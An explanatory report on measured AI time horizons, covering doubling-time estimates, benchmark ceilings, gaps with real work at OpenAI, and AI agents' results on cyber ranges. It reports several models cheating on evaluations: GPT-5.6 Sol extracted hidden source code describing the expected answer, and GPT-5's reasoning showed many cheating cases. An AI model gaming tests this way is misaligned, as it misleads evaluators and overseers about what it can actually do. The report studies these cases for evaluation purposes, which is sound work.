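The intervals for those two models overlap a lot, but that doesn't make it likely that Opus 4.6 is the weaker one. Much of the uncertainty is about whether the tasks are typical, and both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would lengthen both horizons.

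In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This estimate is rough because it uses two points measured on different tasks.

### How fast the horizon is doubling

To calculate a doubling time, METR takes the models that had the longest horizons when they came out and plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points lie on a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. The result depends on which models and tasks go into the plot:

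| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, models from 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The 131-day estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The interval for the November estimate is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which means between fivefold and fiftyfold growth in a year. Seven months is well above that range, so growth has almost certainly been faster recently than over the whole period since 2019. The November doubling time falls between the two from January, however, so the estimates do not show growth speeding up with every update.

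The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the revised ones. The revised tasks shortened the horizons of older models and lengthened those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks reflect a slightly different trend because they have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but it considers them an improvement overall.

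METR had not retested any models from before 2023 on the revised tasks. When it used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead, the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, the same as with the original tasks. This figure comes from a single trend line through all the years, so it does not show the recent speed-up.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also found that the growth had become faster. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

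Some of the growth in the horizon in 2023 and 2024 may have required only a small improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The horizon doubled about four times between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three of those doublings were below 30 minutes. The same explanation cannot account for the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which was all above that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

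The trends for 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, according to METR, which expects the same of horizons at higher success rates.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can measure a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Otherwise, it can't show how much better one strong model is than another. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less.

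Opus 4.6 came close to the ceiling of METR's task set that same month. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The estimate becomes so uncertain because agents with very different horizons can pass similar numbers of tasks. If success follows the logistic curve with a slope of 1, an agent with a 50-hour horizon would pass 76% of 16-hour tasks, and an agent with a 100-hour horizon would pass 86%. On ten such tasks, the second agent would pass only about one more, a difference that could easily be luck. If an agent passed every task in the set, the data would put no upper limit on its horizon.

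With newer models, the upper end of the confidence interval moves away from the estimate faster than the lower end does. The upper end was 1.8 times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.3 times for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6. Adding long tasks to the task set brings the upper end closer to the estimate. For Opus 4.5, it was 4.4 times the estimate on the original set and 2.3 times on the revised set, which has more long tasks.

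On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of measurements, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite had too few long tasks that the best models could not do.

Modelling choices that would otherwise matter little can also change the result near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the March correction as an example. For recent models, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

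Cheating also makes the estimates less certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating attempts and whether it counted them as successes. Rescoring a few attempts can change the estimate a lot when only a few long tasks separate the best models.

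A test at its ceiling can also make steady progress look like a plateau. Imagine a test made up entirely of eight-hour tasks, and four generations of agents, each with a horizon eight times longer than the last. With the same curve as before, their scores would be:

| Agent's 50% horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 89% |
| 512 hours | 98% |

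The second and third generations each gain 39 percentage points, while the fourth gains fewer than ten. A chart of these scores would flatten even though the horizon had grown as fast as before. If a few tasks were faulty, the scores might stop rising. To detect a real plateau, testers need many tasks that the best models still fail, and must then show that new models keep failing them.

### Longer tasks and their cost

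The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 raise the ceiling, but human times are harder to measure for such tasks.

METR lacked measured times for most of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all its tasks use an expert's time estimate because METR could not get a valid measurement.

The main obstacle to adding long tasks is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Failed attempts would add to this, and people often fail METR's harder tasks.

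If the horizon keeps doubling at the November pace, timing people on the same number of tasks near the best models' horizon would take about ten times as many hours of human work after one year, and about a hundred times as many after two. Testers will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take people, and those estimates will become harder to check.

### How much errors in the human times matter

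An error in the human times can affect the horizons without affecting the doubling time. ErnestScribbler tested this in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026. METR's method treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts at each task, the failed attempts, and the tasks nobody had completed, then calculated how the added uncertainty affected the horizons and doubling times.

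The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. That widening reflects random errors, which partly cancel out across many tasks. But a systematic error, which makes all the human times too long or too short, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if it were as large as the typical difference between people.

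For example, if every recorded time were 2.3 times too long, the rise from one hour to 27 hours would really be from 26 minutes to just under 12 hours. The later horizon would still be 27 times the earlier one, so the doubling time would stay the same. On METR's plot, every point would move down by the same distance and the slope would not change.

The doubling time would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible cause that the available data could not test. These people would finish the harder tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the harder tasks would look shorter than they should.

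In that case, METR would be underestimating the growth. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are right, but the people timed on the 27-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the short ones. At the slower group's pace, the 27-hour tasks would take 54 hours. The horizon would then have grown from one hour to 54 in 20 months, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 4.2. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

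### Why growth sped up

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers greatly expanded this training in 2024 and 2025. It works best when a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind.

If reinforcement learning was the cause, progress should have sped up most on tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found roughly this pattern. Progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that gives models no external tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test. This is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results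 from before the new training methods and might have missed a change.

Progress was also more gradual than some people expected. ryan_greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR was then using. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

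Higher spending on running the models may explain some of the growth too. *METR time horizons*, a post responding to Time Horizon 1.1, reports that Ord has argued this spending was the main driver of recent progress. Larger budgets can lengthen a horizon, as AISI estimated for capture-the-flag tasks, but newer models also tend to outperform older ones on the same budget, so spending can't explain all of the growth.

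More recently, AI systems may have started to speed up the research that produces their successors. METR had unusual access to Anthropic to examine this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

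The public evidence for this is limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The main measure was also the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rather than the time horizon.

If the growth of time horizons had sped up by the same factor of two, their doubling time would have fallen from about three months to about a month and a half, below the 2.1 months at the lower end of METR's November interval. Both findings could still be right, because a trend that covers models from before and after October 2025 would average the slower and faster periods, and progress at one company may differ from progress among public models in general.

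### Will the growth slow down?

The main argument for a slowdown is that developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. Suppose it starts at 1% of the computing power spent on training. Making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to nearly twice the original, and a third brings it to about eleven times the original. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total, which depends on how many chips the company can buy.

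*METR time horizons* uses this argument to predict a return to seven-month doublings by 2027. Before 2024, training compute grew three- to fourfold a year, and so did time horizons. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than seven-month doublings would have. The post also argues that computing power cannot keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars.

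The slowdown had not appeared in METR's measurements by November 2026, when the estimated doubling time was still about three and a half months. But a change in the last few months would be hard to see, because a trend line averages over models released at different times.

AI's contribution to research could also offset a slowdown. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without hitting a shortage of computing power for experiments. He takes this as evidence that such a shortage need not prevent a large speed-up, but thinks one could still limit progress later. Some of the recent progress also came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, which may not last.

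We can't tell from the published horizons which of these views is right. Moss fitted four statistical models of growth to METR's data. All four fitted past progress about equally well but made very different predictions. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because small changes in the data would change the predicted ceiling enormously.

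Extending the November trend gives a 50% horizon of about 200 hours in July 2027, or five 40-hour weeks of human work. Kinniment and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. Growing from 27 hours to 200 requires about 2.9 doublings, which take six months at the fast end of their interval, ten months at the central estimate and 14 months at the slow end. At the central estimate, a horizon of 27 hours in late November would grow to only about 125 hours by July. The trend line must therefore have been above 27 hours in late November, perhaps because the 27-hour model came out some months before the update.

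Cotra's forecasts show how quickly such estimates can change. In January 2026, she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The old seven-month trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November figure is much closer to her first forecast than to her second, but the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, so we can't tell from it which forecast was better.

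In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects to applying these extrapolations to real work. He points out that the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Horizons on well-specified test tasks could keep growing even if those on ordinary research work grew more slowly.

Cotra doubts that "time horizon" keeps its meaning once tasks take several weeks, so even a correct forecast might become hard to interpret. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. But a team can design a month-long software project, divide up the work and build the parts at the same time, so the project may be a collection of shorter tasks.

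If all long projects divided this cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into fully independent parts might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team.

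One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring very long tasks by how many days or weeks a large team would need, instead of how many hours one person would. On that scale, a project that 20 people could finish in a week would count as a week-long task, even if one person would need several months.

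## Do the measured horizons hold in other fields and in real work?

Time horizons have also grown in several fields outside software, although in some of them the horizons are up to a hundred times shorter than in software. In real work, agents fail on much shorter tasks than METR's measurements suggest. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the agents' ability and how much from differences in what researchers count. The answer matters because, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

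### Similar growth at very different levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared fields using nine existing tests that covered mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use, video, robotics and driving. METR took human completion times from the tests' own data where they existed and estimated the rest, so these horizons are rougher than those for its software tasks.

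In software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of the time had 50% horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. When models had to use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

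A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind software. METR thought poor tools might explain some of the gap, in which case better scaffolds could close it sooner. Agents have improved at this kind of work since then. In the Odysseys tests of 2026, Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of long web tasks within 100 steps, and many of those tasks would take a person far longer than two minutes.

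A horizon is only meaningful if success falls as tasks get longer. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos lasting up to an hour, models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, but the question may concern a single scene.

Fitting a logistic curve to such results can give absurd horizons. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly for one-minute videos and 66% for one-hour videos. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at a video length of nearly 300 years. The horizon is that long because video length has little to do with how hard these questions are, not because the model can do work that would take a person 300 years.

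### What the software tasks leave out

METR's original tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. A request at work is often vaguer, such as "the export feature is confusing customers, can you sort it out?" Someone has to find out which customers are confused, remember why the team built the feature that way, agree on a change with the people who maintain related code, and decide when the result is good enough. An agent that programs very well can still do these things badly.

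Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such complications matter. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as a situation that changes while the agent works, limited resources and a problem unlike any the agent is likely to have seen. They then gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, and each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier half and a less messy half, success had improved at a similar rate in both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

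Even that half was fairly tidy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their results are good evidence that a little messiness does not stop progress, but they don't cover tasks as messy as a research project.

### When people judge the work

An automatic test can pass work that a person would reject. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR gave 18 tasks from real open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged that a maintainer could not add any of the code they reviewed to the project without changes.

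The code often did its main job but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was hard to read. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. Such code still saves time, so it shouldn't count as a complete failure, but counting it as a success would overstate how much a person can delegate without checking.

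In a larger METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

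On average, the share of changes that the maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. On the logistic curve with a one-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1, subtracting 24 points from every success rate shortens the horizon to 21 minutes. If the shortfall stays the same for newer models, their horizons will still grow at the same rate.

The agents submitted their changes once, without seeing the reviewers' comments, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work. An agent that could revise its work in response to comments might get many more changes accepted, so METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

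Automatic scores can also be too high because agents cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating during tests. METR can examine suspicious attempts before it publishes a horizon, but a company that delegates thousands of tasks a day may not notice that an agent has passed a test without doing the job.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

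OpenAI has measured how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

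| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fell with task length in both months and rose over time in both length bands, as in METR's tests. But the kind of work made a much bigger difference than length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two length bands in October.

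OpenAI cautions that some of the growth in the table may come from changes in the work researchers assigned, rather than from better agents. Its September report shows that researchers used agents mainly to write code in January, and by August had also greatly increased their use of agents for monitoring and technical help.

Such a shift can raise the average success rate even if agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only the two kinds of work above, and agents' success rates on each stay the same. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 52%. But as researchers come to trust their agents, they may also delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

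The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Human help also made a big difference. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention from a researcher, so counting assisted successes would have more than doubled the success rate in that band. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, while METR's agents work alone.

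### A rough horizon for OpenAI's internal work

The two bands are enough for a rough comparison with METR's horizons. Suppose that the typical tasks in them take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the bands. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
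| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months but within the range of its estimates for different periods and task sets. The 80% horizon hardly grows, because the October curve is shallower.

A logistic curve with two unknowns always fits two points exactly, so this calculation cannot test whether the curve suits OpenAI's tasks. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than any task in the table. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16.

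The October curve is shallow, as one would expect if the collection mixed easy and hard tasks at every length. Such a mixture would also keep success below 80% on quite short tasks.

### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies contradict the forecasts that people make from METR's chart. He compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with estimates based on tests:

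| Estimate being compared | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Test-based estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Test-based estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes in the rough calculation above.

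Naam blames the gap on how researchers build tests. They need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so they tend to choose clear-cut ones and leave out the messiness of real work. He says METR understands this problem and is working on it. He also argues that the gap is widening, citing how slowly OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October.

The test-based horizons in Naam's comparison are themselves estimates, converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the horizons METR would be expected to measure. Naam acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the best measure for this purpose.

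The conversion seems reasonable for the same-model comparison. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, multiplying the internal horizons by 33 and 41 gives test-based 80% horizons of 6.6 and 6.2 hours. METR's longest 50% horizon in November was 27 hours. Since 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, the corresponding 80% horizon would be between 4.5 and 6.8 hours.

The 26.7-hour estimate is harder to defend as an 80% horizon, because it is about as long as the best 50% horizon that METR reported more than two months later. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore reflect the extrapolation more than METR's measurements. They also compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google use. Naam also discusses the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain part of these larger ratios, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each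 model with itself. Anthropic has not published comparable data that would settle the matter.

The same-model gap is still large, but differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate human time could account for much of it. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates instead describe its own researchers, who know the code, its estimate for the same task would be much shorter. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on the same repairs. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 2- to 7-fold. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take", so the size of this correction is unknown.

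Ordinary errors in METR's human completion times could not explain the gap. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered changes horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would still leave a 14-fold difference.

Impossible tasks, the subject of another objection that Naam addresses, may matter more. METR removes tasks that turn out to be faulty, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no solution or to use data that it cannot open. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the impossible tasks cut the agent's 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%.

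The internal data fit this pattern. At 50% success, METR's best horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the rough estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's work in October, while Naam's ratio at 80% success is 33. But a wide mix of easy and hard tasks would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that many of the tasks were impossible.

Whether to count impossible tasks depends on the purpose of the measurement. Failing them does not reflect an agent's ability, but a manager deciding what to delegate cannot always identify them in advance, and so needs to know how often the agent will return finished work when they are included.

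Comparing horizons in minutes may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and the internal 80% horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within that range. If the same were true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement in ability could raise the 12-minute horizon to 30 minutes and reduce the gap from 33-fold to 13-fold. Nobody has published the data needed to check this.

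Naam is therefore right that a company can't use METR's horizons to decide how long a task it can safely hand over. His ratios are weaker evidence that METR has overestimated what agents can do on METR's own tasks, because his figures and METR's are based on different tasks, different people as the standard and different definitions of success. His argument about growth depends heavily on which success rate is used. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's two bands, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

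### Tasks that require judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks closer to the parts of research that its earlier tests left out. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Models were weaker on tasks that depended on judgement, but were improving there too.

In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough for its researchers to use.

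In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading and scoring an argument takes little time, so the models' difficulty probably had more to do with judgement than with length. A time horizon would be a poor summary of such results.

One explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers. Checking whether a new research direction was a good choice is harder and may take months. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

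Slow or expensive feedback also makes a task harder during the attempt itself. An agent that can test a program in ten seconds can try hundreds of bad ideas and still succeed. If each test uses a thousand chips for a week, the agent has to judge which ideas are worth trying before it sees any results. Success on the first kind of task is weak evidence of success on the second, even if both would take a person the same number of working hours.

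METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that it will remain difficult to tell how quickly models are improving at hard-to-verify tasks. Experts have to score each result, they may disagree, and a score such as "borderline above the bar" does not convert into hours. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

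## How do agents perform on long cyber tasks?

The best AI agents can now take over a simulated company network without human help. The newest result is from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), in which two OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run on the hardest network AISI had built, typically after 15 to 43 hours of work. In March, the best agent had got about two-thirds of the way through a much easier network.

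### Single exercises and whole networks

Researchers use two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent gets one target, such as a program with a weakness, and passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers. The agent has to complete a sequence of steps, each of which gives it information or access it needs for the next.

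AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 computers. A human expert would need an estimated 14 hours to complete it according to the March study, but 20 hours according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April.

AISI built its ranges because even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation. In a range, small error rates compound across steps. An agent that completed each of the 32 steps 95% of the time and could not recover from a failure would finish the range 19% of the time. Agents also have to remember what they found hours earlier and decide when to give up on an approach.

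Some capture-the-flag tests are now almost too easy for agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused tasks from a study by the research organisation RAND, in which people with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder tasks. Agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in the public test CyBench, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

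AISI's own suite is harder. It has 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty, and no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives more recent pass rates on those tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted route for the agent to find. AISI gave the agents a goal and left them to work out how to reach it.

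Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical time and cost of a run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on its earlier ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

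These times are how long the agents took, so they don't show how long a person would need for the task. Some news coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one.

A setup mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. This made the task easier, and the agents may have skipped part of the work. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents separately with and without the extra access.

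The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so an agent could work for 40 hours without anyone interrupting it. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

The first time AISI used Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded every time, so the success rate cannot show which is better, although the newer one was faster and cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also hard to interpret because, according to Thesis9, AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

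The improvement looks less sudden on tests with many tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark requires an agent to plan a whole operation, adapt and recover from failures. A modest gain in ability can take a single network from impossible to routine, but many tasks don't all become possible at once, so their average success rate rises more gradually.

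Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, also gave both models challenges on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This test still has tasks that neither model can do. The difficulty labels imperfectly match how hard the challenges are for agents. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

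### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI has also applied METR's time-horizon method to its suite of self-contained cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates an 80% horizon for each model, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Few people have been timed on those six. Agents could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task.

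In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models released since late 2024. The horizon would become 2.8 times longer in a year at the November rate and nearly six times longer at the February rate. Leaving out any one model moved the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on a single unusual result.

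Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The two models' horizons were also becoming difficult to measure. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview passed every attempt at the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 passed every attempt at five of them with the limit, and every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed it.

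As with METR's task set, a perfect score on a few long tasks is weak evidence of how far an agent's ability extends beyond them. Suppose each of the six tasks takes ten hours, and success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1. An agent with an 80% horizon of ten hours would have a 26% chance of passing all six, if it tried each once and the results were independent. An agent with an 80% horizon of 50 hours, five times as long, would have a 75% chance, which is only about three times as high.

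AISI could calculate horizons only with the token limit, because agents failed too rarely without it.

With a token limit, an agent can lengthen its horizon by solving harder tasks or by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens. AISI later estimated a 14-hour horizon with a limit of 50 million tokens. That is longer than any task in the May suite, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the data.

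Agents that succeed on the longest tasks still fail some hard ones. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of their attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks, even with 50 million tokens.

### Other estimates of cyber horizons

Other researchers have also found that cyber horizons double within months, but their horizon estimates are hard to compare. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five existing tests, with tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. On these tests, the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

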